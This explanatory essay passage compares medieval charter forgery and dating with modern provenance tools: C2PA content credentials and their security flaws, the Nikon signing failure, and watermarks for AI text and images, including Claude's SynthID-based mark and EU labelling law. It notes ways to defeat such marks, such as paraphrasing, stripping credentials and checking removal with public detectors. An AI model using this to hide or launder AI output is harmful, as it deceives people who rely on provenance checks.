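Since the late twentieth century, historians and statisticians at the University of Toronto have automated part of this comparison. Their project, the Documents of Early England Data Set (DEEDS), deals with undated English charters. William the Conqueror brought over the Norman habit of issuing charters without dates, and fewer than one in ten from 1066 to 1307 were dated. More than a million charters survive from that period.

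Wording can help expose a forgery, because phrases came into and fell out of use. Donors mentioned "my friends living and dead" between about 1150 and 1240. The greeting "to French and English" fell out of use after England lost Normandy in 1204. In *Dating Medieval English Charters*, Tilahun, Feuerverger and Gervers (2012) used 3,353 charters that historians had dated to within a year to develop a program that estimates a charter's date from its wording. They gave the program 2,608 charters as examples and kept the rest to adjust and test it.

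For each phrase *s* in a charter, the program estimates how common the phrase was in any year *t*:

p_s(t) = Σ n_s(D) × K(t_D − t) / Σ N(D) × K(t_D − t)

The sums run over all the example charters. For a charter D dated t_D, n_s(D) is the number of times the phrase occurs and N(D) is the total number of phrases. K is a weight that is largest when t_D is close to *t* and shrinks as the gap grows, so the estimate for each year also uses charters from nearby years. The program then multiplies the values of p_s(t) for all the phrases in the undated charter and picks the year with the highest product. "To French and English" would sharply lower the product for 1250. Common words such as *et* ("and") hardly affect the result, because they are equally frequent in every year.

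| Method | Median error, in years | Average error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average date every time | 25 | 37 |
| Single words | 8 | 12.5 |
| Two-word phrases | 6 | 9 |
| Four-word phrases | 7 | 12.4 |

Two-word phrases worked best for dating the charters, because longer phrases carry more information but turn up too rarely. The average error is larger than the median because the program was badly wrong about a few charters. *Temporal Sequencing of Documents* (Gervers and Tilahun, 2023) reports that later work on the project reduced the median error to about five years.

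The method also had an unplanned test when someone found a medieval English charter in a forgotten drawer of a library at Brock University in Ontario. Historians first dated it to the fourteenth century, then to the thirteenth. A doctoral student, Robin Sutherland-Harris, used the patent rolls and the records of travelling judges to narrow the date to 1235–1245. The program estimated 1246.

Tilahun and colleagues mention detecting forgeries only as a possible use of their dating program. A charter that claims to be from 1130 but uses phrases typical of 1200 would be suspect. However, the program misses the true date of half of all genuine charters by six years or more, so it could not expose the many twelfth-century houses that forged charters within a few years of the event recorded. Forgers who changed only the names in a genuine charter would also keep phrases of the right date. Scribes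 sometimes modernised the wording of genuine charters as they copied them, which would make those charters look forged.

The corpus also contains very little from before 1160, the period in which forgery was most common. The program therefore has few examples from the reigns of William the Conqueror and Henry I, whose names forgers often used.

Other software works on images or on less tidy texts. *Is text normalization relevant for classifying medieval charters?* (2024) treats a charter's date and place as the main things to identify, and notes that inconsistent copies and automatic transcription errors make both harder to determine. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes first experiments using machine learning to pick out basic visual features of charters. Both approaches help historians judge authenticity but do not replace their judgement.

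### What an examiner needed

Judging by style worked best when the examiner had many trustworthy documents, the issuing office had fixed habits, and the forger could not study the same documents. Tilahun and colleagues credit their results to the first two conditions, in their case a large set of securely dated charters and formulaic text.

Trust in the documents used as a standard was the hardest to establish, because someone first had to decide which ones were genuine. Agreement between unconnected archives is good evidence. If distant abbeys hold charters of one king in the same hand, his writing office is the most likely source. But the Lewes scribe forged for Coventry and Gloucester as well as Westminster, so three archives share his ruled lines and old-fashioned *g*. Mistakes can also spread through print, because historians may rely on a published date to date other charters. An editor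 of the Colchester cartulary once misdated a royal charter by more than two hundred years because he did not recognise the king's title.

For some periods, too few originals survive. Only about 300 of the roughly 1,600 surviving Anglo-Saxon charters can be considered originals, and Gervers and Tilahun note that experts find many forgeries among the rest hard to tell from genuine texts. They designed a method for such cases that puts undated documents in order without any dated examples, by assuming that word use changes gradually. It did better than random ordering on dated charters from 1120 to 1300. The assumption would be much less reliable for forged texts, because a forger deliberately mixes the language of two periods.

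Unusual wording was stronger evidence of forgery when the supposed issuer had fixed habits. Around 1200, a papal letter that called an archbishop "son" was almost certainly false. In the reign of Louis the Pious, an abbey might write its own genuine imperial charter, so an unusual phrase could be the abbey's ordinary style. AI detectors similarly depend on differences between writers' habits.

Forgers often saw some of the right documents, in their own archives or in formularies, but could still get details wrong. Thietmar had a charter of 974 in front of him but drew the monogram the way emperors completed it in his own time, because he did not know that the difference mattered. Later scholars can catch such mistakes because they see far more documents than any one forger could, and the forger cannot go back and correct his work. Their findings came too late to help a bishop or abbey that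 had already lost land to a forgery.

Forgery also continued long after Mabillon set out his method. In the late eighteenth century an Italian, Domenico Cicci, probably forged up to 200 "medieval" charters in which his ancestors appeared as bishops, notaries and crusaders, and his family did enter the nobility. The University of Göttingen's *Tracking Down the Forger of a Charter* describes how a historian there, working with Italian colleagues, recognised one of the forgeries from inconsistencies in its text. Scholars had nearly redated a church because of it, and many of Cicci's other charters may still be filed as genuine in archives.

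## Are signed content credentials the modern seal?

Signed content credentials are the closest modern equivalent of the seal, and they fix its worst fault. A forger could attach a genuine papal seal to a false letter, but a credential attached to the wrong picture fails when software checks it. Most of the seal's other faults remain. Anyone can strip a credential from a file, and a photographer can use a signing camera to photograph a staged scene. In 2025, a camera on sale to news photographers signed an AI-generated picture.

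### How a credential works

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to C2PA's explainer, a credential starts as a list of statements about a file, called assertions. The camera or program that makes the file writes the list, which can cover the time and place of capture, the device, later edits and any use of AI.

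One assertion is a hash of the picture, a short code that a fixed formula computes from its data. A common formula, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, however large the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to make a second picture with the same code.

The tool then hashes the assertions and collects these hashes in a single record, the claim. It signs the claim with a private key, a long secret number stored in the device or on a server. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which most tools store inside the file.

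A signature alone shows only that someone used a certain key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a product or an organisation, and the viewer's software checks the certificate against a trust list of signers that C2PA accepts. C2PA (2025) describes a second list, for timestamp authorities, which are outside services that sign a statement of when they received a signature. The lists do the same job as the specimen that Innocent III sent to his archbishops in 1198 so that they could compare seals.

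Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe what the viewer's software checks:

1. It looks for a signed manifest in the file.
2. It tests the signature with the public key, and confirms that the certificate is valid and the signer is on a trust list.
3. It computes the hash again from the file it received. If *x* is the protected part of the file, H the formula and *h* the hash in the manifest, the check succeeds only if H(*x*) = *h*.

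When all three steps succeed, the viewer knows that a listed signer made these statements about this file and that nobody has since changed the protected parts. According to C2PA's explainer, the result does not show whether the statements are true.

A medieval seal represented a person, such as a pope or an abbot. The signature on a credential usually belongs to the hardware or software that created or edited the file. C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions, partly to protect privacy. Without such an extension, a camera's credential identifies the camera but not the photographer.

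### A news photograph from camera to social network

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports content credentials. The camera signs the picture, and the file leaves the camera with a complete credential.

The photographer then brightens and crops the picture in an editing program. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the program supports credentials, it first checks the camera's credential, then writes a new one with a list of the edits and a hash of the edited picture. The new credential also includes the old one and identifies the original photo as an "ingredient".

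The camera's statements survive this step, but a later viewer can't check them as thoroughly. The file normally no longer contains the original pixels, so the viewer can't compare them with the camera's hash. The viewer must rely on the editing program's record that the hash matched when the photograph came in. Readers of Henry II's charter for Breamore Priory relied in the same way on the royal clerks, who had copied from a forgery. A program that compares hashes is much harder to fool than those clerks were, as long as nobody has tampered with it.

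At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph again with older software that ignores credentials. The file now has either no credential or one that fails the third check. A program that supports credentials can later sign the picture again. Under C2PA's rules, the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop. The final credential is valid even though its history has a gap.

The newspaper's publishing system can add its own signature. This may be the most useful to readers, who have probably heard of the newspaper and know nothing about the photographer's software.

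Finally, the newspaper posts the photograph on a social network. Networks usually recompress pictures, which changes the data, and many discard the manifest. The engineer Sean Goedecke writes that a picture sent as a Facebook message and then downloaded has lost its credential. A screenshot also lacks the credential, because it copies only what is on the screen.

Young and colleagues compared what users see on five platforms, using an image made with Microsoft Designer and signed on 17 February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the image chose to declare it AI-made. Someone posting a fake to deceive people would presumably not declare it.

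### Two promises and three missing goals

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, of the firm Hacker Factor, was already a prominent critic of C2PA. The team tested products and also used formal methods, which means describing the exchange of messages in logic so that software can search for ways to attack it.

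They found that the C2PA specification makes only two security claims, and argued that any such system needs three more and that C2PA achieves none of the five.

| Security goal | Who set it | Main weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Software can detect tampering with the credential | C2PA | Software may accept a signature from a key that the issuer has cancelled |
| Software can detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
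| The signing device and the viewer's software agree on the time of signing | The critics | Someone can replace the timestamp without the software noticing |
| Approved tools agree about the same file | The critics | One tool may call a file valid and another call it invalid |
| Software can detect a change anywhere in the file | The critics | Some parts of the file have no protection |

C2PA lets a tool leave some data out of the hash because a photographer may need to remove the location from a picture without invalidating its credential. The critics changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a C2PA-approved tool displayed the false location. They suggest protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle later removals.

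A cancelled key is a more serious fault than a false date or location, because whoever controls the key can sign any picture. A false date or location leaves the picture intact, but it could make a real photograph of an old flood look like evidence of a new one. The critics object to how C2PA put the parts together. They did not break the hash or the signature formula, and they describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested".

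They also criticised the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products, for relying largely on what companies reported about their own products and not examining the source code. They concluded that nobody should yet depend on content credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### How C2PA's supporters answer

C2PA presents the standard as one aid among several, alongside fact-checking, media literacy and forensic examination. It chose some of the features that the critics attack in order to protect privacy. In one example in the explainer, a person films police violence at a protest. A human rights organisation later removes the details that identify the person, and the footage still has a credential that the organisation can show a court.

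C2PA also distinguishes its specification from the products companies build from it. This is a fair answer when a product breaks the rules, but a weaker one for cancelled keys, because the specification itself makes checking for them optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues did their full study on version 2.2 of the specification and an early version of the conformance programme. They say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 (January 2026) incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 (April 2026) fixed none of the remaining problems.

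Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but in its report, which came out before the critique, Young and colleagues rated only 20 of 60 possible combinations of results as high confidence. These were the combinations a file could give if its maker had used a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint together. In 16 of the 20, the file's own credential was valid. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored copy of the credential, and the hash in that copy matched the file. All 20 required an exact match of hashes.

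They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly mark the others. They limit the high-confidence rating to files that a company generates and signs on its own secure servers. They consider high confidence unattainable when an ordinary camera adds the credential offline, because the person holding the camera may have tampered with it. The papal chancery could likewise vouch for a letter it had written and sealed itself, but not for what happened in other offices.

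Young and colleagues call the conformance programme a transparent, industry-wide process that keeps the trust list up to date, while the critics found little technical checking. Both could be right, since the critics examined an early version and the programme began to set security levels for certificates in version 2.3. Neither report measures how often a certified product accepts a false credential.

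### Moving a seal to another text

The string trick in the Milan case worked because a papal letter's lead seal was only tied to it, and nothing about the seal depended on the letter's words.

The signature on a credential covers the hash of the content, so it cannot validate any other picture. If a forger copies the manifest of a real photograph into a false one, the false one will fail the third check. The same check catches most alterations to a genuine file, including the "slight erasure" that Innocent warned about. The viewer needs no skill or specimen documents to use it.

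A forger can still alter the parts of a signed file that the tool left out of the hash, just as the Canterbury scribe rewrote a writ above its genuine seal.

A forger can also remove the old credential and sign the false picture with a new one. The new signature needs a key from someone on the trust list, so most serious forgeries depend on access to such a key.

### A matrix in every camera

An English king normally had one great seal, which his chancery kept. Cameras that attach signed credentials to photos need signing keys, and buyers take those cameras home. A buyer can therefore hold the modern equivalent of the seal matrix and also have a reason to misuse it.

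Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but according to Young and colleagues, it does little to stop the wrong program on the device from using the key. On a personal computer, the owner can replace or alter almost any program, including the one that writes credentials. Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect when someone has removed the built-in restrictions, and they shield the signing program from other software. Expensive press cameras may also have secure chips.

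Misusing a signing key differs from what the Westminster monks did. They made false seal matrices, which an expert could have detected by comparison with genuine impressions. A signature from a misused key is identical to a legitimate one, so comparing it with other signatures will never expose the misuse.

C2PA version 2.3 gives certificates different security levels, so software can distinguish a signature made on a protected server from one made on an ordinary laptop. Young and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to show these levels to the public, or whether people will understand them.

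### The Nikon certificates

In August 2025 Nikon announced that its Z6III camera would support C2PA credentials, through a service intended mainly for news organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Soon afterwards a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the signed image was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

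Nikon suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the company's apology, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. As far as these accounts show, nobody had stolen a key. The camera itself signed the false picture, so the case also resembles the false letter that someone slipped into the chancery's pile.

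The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but PetaPixel found that cameras that already had one could still sign. Revocation should have dealt with those cameras, but online checking tools kept accepting their pictures, even though C2PA's own software kit included code to check whether a certificate had been revoked. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

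Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. Months later they checked one of Horshack's images with two approved tools. Adobe's showed the signature as valid and the other showed it as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

Richard I had more success in 1198, when he ordered everyone with a charter under his old seal to bring it for renewal. The holders had to act, and a judge could tell from the wax which seal a charter had. Nikon's announcement relied instead on the tools people used to check pictures, and some of those tools did not respond to it.

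C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the viewer's software to ask online about a particular certificate, which may reveal what the viewer is looking at. The critics would let software download the whole list of revoked certificates, so that nobody learns which one the viewer needed.

Revocation also affects honest users. Nikon cancelled the certificates of photographers who had done nothing wrong, just as Richard made people with valid charters pay for new ones. A trusted timestamp should help, because it lets software accept what a key signed while its certificate was valid. But this works only if nobody can change the timestamp, and the critics showed that someone could.

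Certificates also expire, whereas Poole could still count the dots on lead seals after seven centuries. Under the specification, software can keep checking a signature indefinitely if the signature has a trusted timestamp. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project was valid in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential can fail while officials must still keep the record.

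### True signatures on false scenes

A camera is even less able to check the scene in front of it than the papal sealing officer was to check the letters in his pile. If someone photographs a screen or a staged accident, the camera can still give the photo a valid signature.

Some camera makers have begun to guard against photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image. This should stop the easiest deception, but a scene staged with actors would still pass.

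Apple (2026) took a different approach with Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple argues that C2PA attaches information after capture, and that any link in the chain of edits can fail without the viewer being able to tell. In Apple's system the sensor itself signs the data, and Apple's servers turn the data into a picture that nobody can alter. People can view this picture, which Apple compares to a digital negative, next to the edited photograph. It serves roughly the same purpose as the Treasury's copy of a final concord, except that the photographer keeps it.

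Whitcombe (2026), in *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, likens the result to "a tamper-proof seal". The system also shares weaknesses with a seal. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers asked what the system proves if someone photographs a screen, and pointed out that its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's servers. Apple's design shortens the chain a viewer has to trust, but that chain ends with one company.

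True credentials can also mislead people about real photographs. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The new credential truthfully records the use of AI, but a platform that shows only a short AI label makes the whole picture look AI-generated. Innocent's list of forgeries includes no such case, since all his forgers wanted false letters to pass as genuine. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is, with a small copy of the original. A watermark can cause similar confusion, or contradict the credential.

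### Who signs and who strips

By late 2026 a photographer could choose from several cameras that sign pictures. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10, the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, among others. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who pay for a licence. In December 2026 the service covered still pictures but not video.

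Some AI generators also sign their output. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators up to October 2026, lists C2PA credentials and a watermark for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, and a watermark for Google's Nano Banana 2. A valid credential therefore doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph, and the viewer has to read the credential's contents. People can also run downloadable models such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 on their own computers, where no company can ensure that the output has a credential.

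Content credentials are most likely to fail at the platforms. Goedecke estimates that a credential adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file. At 100 kilobytes each, a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes of storage, and the platform would have to send the extra data every time someone viewed a picture. He doubts that social media companies will pay for this without regulation.

California has passed such a law. As Young and colleagues describe it, large platforms will have to look for standard provenance data from January 2027, keep it where technically feasible, and show users any information it contains about the use of AI or a camera. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders sold in the state will have to let users add provenance data. Young and colleagues worry that the wording also covers older kinds of unsigned data, which anyone can edit, and that platforms will therefore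 display false information.

### When there is no credential

In 1123, Canterbury's excuse was that its seals had been lost. A similar excuse is believable today for a photograph that lacks a credential, because posting a picture online can remove it.

Most pictures have never had a signed content credential. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports on its page *C2PA content credentials* that only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent) in a sample it collected between May and July 2026 had a C2PA manifest.

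The arithmetic for a missing entry in a register also applies to a missing credential. If IPTC's figure is the share of genuine pictures that have credentials, and no false pictures have them, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is false by only 1.002. If 200 of 1,000 pictures are false, a missing credential would raise the chance that a picture is false from 20 per cent to 20.04 per cent.

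C2PA can store a copy of the credential elsewhere and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it again. This would help when a credential has been stripped from a file, but not when nobody signed the picture. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create two classes of media. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow suspicious of unsigned pictures anyway as signing becomes common. That suspicion would hurt witnesses to abuses who have only an ordinary phone, much as Alexander III's ruling hurt honest landowners whose charters had no seal.

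For now, credentials are more useful for supporting genuine pictures than for exposing false ones, as the papal registers were for letters. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), sees this in wartime Ukraine, where the public broadcaster faces a flood of false video. People once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but it is becoming mainly a way to prove that real footage is real. Japanese broadcasters have the further problem that they can't send the credentials over the air with their programmes.

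## Do watermarks help when they mark the artificial and not the genuine?

Watermarks help people recognise content from the AI companies that add them, which now include the makers of some of the most widely used tools. They do not reveal forgeries made with tools that add no watermark, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a picture or text is genuine.

### The opposite of a seal

The owner of a charter wanted to keep its seal because the seal vouched for the document, whereas someone who passes off an AI-made picture as a photograph wants to remove its watermark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that an AI watermark should therefore be hard to remove, while a traditional watermark should be hard to forge. An AI watermark should also survive a good deal of alteration, unlike the signature on a content credential.

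An AI watermark also depends on the company that makes the tool. Medieval forgers, such as the monks of Westminster, did not label their work, and ordering them to do so would have achieved nothing. Marking is possible now because many people use AI through companies that have no stake in any particular deception. The closest medieval parallel is the pattern of dots on papal seals, but the dots marked genuine letters, and anyone with a genuine seal for comparison could check them by counting. Reading an AI watermark usually requires a secret key or the company's own software.

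### Green words and red words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Much later work on text watermarks starts from a scheme that uses this step, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out:

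1. The program uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks a token as usual.

If several words would do equally well, the model is now more likely to pick a green one. If only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model will almost always write it whatever its colour. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows how the program makes the lists can rebuild them for each token and count how many tokens are green.

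Human writers also use green tokens, by chance. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which *g* are green, and the green list contains a share *p* of the vocabulary. The detector computes:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here pT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number. For 200 tokens and a green list with half the vocabulary, pT is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.07. If the text has 140 green tokens, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A text written by someone who knew nothing about the lists would score that high about eight times in a billion.

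Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000. At this threshold, the test detected 98.4 per cent of 500 watermarked passages of about 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were very predictable, typically because the model was repeating a human text it had memorised.

Short texts are much harder to judge. If 35 of 50 tokens are green, the share is 70 per cent, as before, but z is only 2.8, and about one human text in 430 would score that high. Young and colleagues write that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark, and they consider error rates too high for many uses.

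Repetition can cause false alarms, because the formula treats each token as a separate piece of evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name fifty times gains fifty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. Even with an error rate of three in 100,000, a platform that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

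### The watermark in Claude

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods replace the random numbers that decide between suitable words with numbers computed from a secret key and the few words before, rather than favouring a list of words.

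Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards that the moves came from it.

The key can show that Claude probably took part, but not what it did. A translation by Claude has the full watermark, because Claude chose every word. Text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who write a release themselves, use Claude to tidy or translate it, and could end up with an AI mark on their own work. Readers would then be wrong to conclude that a machine made up the contents.

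Few people can check for the mark. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic that the mark is there, or look for it without the key.

In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). The published test makes a model repeat a sentence containing a particular run of digits, then choose one of four words. The watermark ties each choice to the words just before it, so the model's preference should change with the digits. The test found no sign of the watermark in any of ten set-ups.

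An experiment on an open model showed how this could happen. To avoid repetition, SynthID-Text does not mark a word choice if the same preceding words have already occurred. If the program also counts words in the user's request, it leaves out the mark in exactly the places the test checks. Desyatirikov could not tell whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test gave a positive result that was hard to interpret. On Fable, the probability of the favoured word varied by 0.57 depending on the digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that did not yet have the watermark. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the plan set in advance. After Anthropic added the watermark to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size with no refusals, which suggests that the watermark caused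 the shift. But an open model without a watermark also produced a shift that large. An outsider may therefore miss a real watermark or mistake a model's ordinary behaviour for one.

### Marks in pictures and sound

A picture has far more room for a hidden mark than a text, because software can change many pixels slightly without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network, the encoder, makes faint changes to a picture and another, the decoder, recognises them. The encoder works with any generator because it only needs the finished picture. The mark can also hold a message, 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners, which can distinguish one generator's pictures from another's.

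By May 2026, Google had used its SynthID system to mark more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID for images that month and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version and its rivals on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including compression, cropping, noise and colour changes. They set each detector to falsely flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits.

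| Watermark | Detected after edits of varying strength | Detected after the harshest edits | Detected after the harshest combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (partner version) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.1% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |

The edits tested were ordinary ones, not attempts to destroy the watermark. Crops, rotations and other changes of shape damaged the rival watermarks most. StegaStamp survived noise and compression almost perfectly, but human raters saw more flaws in its pictures than in any other system's. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim instead to make the main attacks difficult and resource-intensive.

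### What a missing mark proves

A watermark can disappear by accident, for example when someone quotes one sentence of a long text or edits a picture heavily. People can also remove it on purpose, and researchers have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. Both kinds of loss make a missing watermark weaker evidence that an item is genuine, but they don't weaken a surviving watermark as evidence that AI made it.

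Copying a mark onto a genuine photograph could discredit a real picture of a crime. It also weakens every mark a checker finds as evidence that a picture is artificial. As a partial remedy, Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the picture also resembles one in the company's database of its generator's output.

The arithmetic for medieval registers applies in reverse to watermarks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, a share *c* of those have a readable mark, and no genuine picture has one.

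| Share of AI pictures with a readable mark | Unmarked AI pictures | Share of unmarked pictures that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.38 | 124 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.25% |

The second row uses a figure from a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent of AI image generators. The share of pictures with marks could be much higher than the share of tools, because the popular tools are more likely to add them. But people who want to deceive will choose tools without marks, so *c* is probably low among the pictures that matter most, and a missing mark hardly changes the odds.

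A detected mark can also mislead if AI pictures are rare in the collection. Suppose 1,000 pictures in a million are AI-made, 38 per cent of those carry marks, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 380 AI pictures and about 1,000 genuine ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms would be right. A company can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but it will then miss more marks.

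Anyone can upload a file to check it for OpenAI's marks. If the checker finds none, OpenAI does not conclude that the picture came from elsewhere. But someone trying to remove a mark can use a public checker to find out whether they have succeeded. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to everyone.

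### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A file's content credential and its watermark can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the downloadable model Stable Diffusion XL and gave each a watermark identifying it as AI-made. They then signed copies with either an accurate credential, which recorded that AI had made the picture, or a misleading one, which recorded only an edit in a photo editor and omitted the field about AI, which the C2PA standard makes optional.

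Both credentials had valid signatures. The researchers checked one of the pictures with a public tool for reading credentials. With the honest credential, the tool showed the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it showed the same picture as human-edited and did not mention AI. It warned only that it did not recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from a recognised company would have removed that warning.

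The public tool did not look for a watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues wrote a check that read both signals and flagged any picture that had an AI watermark but a credential that did not mention AI. It caught all 500 contradictory files, and another 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. It made no mistakes on the 1,500 files without a contradiction. However, the watermark was especially robust. If editing had destroyed a weaker one, the misleading credential would have been the only evidence left.

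In 1187, Henry II had no way to choose between the two charters of Edward the Confessor. When a watermark and a credential conflict about whether AI was used, a modern checker has some reason to prefer the watermark, because the generator's maker usually adds it automatically, while the credential depends on what a later signer chose to declare. That preference is safe only if nobody has copied the watermark from another picture.

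### What the law required by December 2026

Companies have had little commercial reason to mark AI content. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, note that OpenAI reportedly kept a watermark out of ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it might put users off. In October 2026 OpenAI began extending its marking to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act.

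Article 50(2) of that act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Council adopted on 29 June, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. That extension has now run out. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

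A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. AI providers that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, offer a way to detect them, and present the detection results clearly (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Organisations that use AI promise to label deepfakes and some published text. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*).

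California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio but not text. China's labelling measures also apply to the platforms where people post, which must look for hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be AI-made.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Machine-readable marks on text, pictures, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
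| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI | Visible labels on deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Visible labels, and hidden labels in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |

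European rules can affect people elsewhere. Anthropic adds its text watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a reliable way to limit the watermark to one region.

### Models that people run themselves

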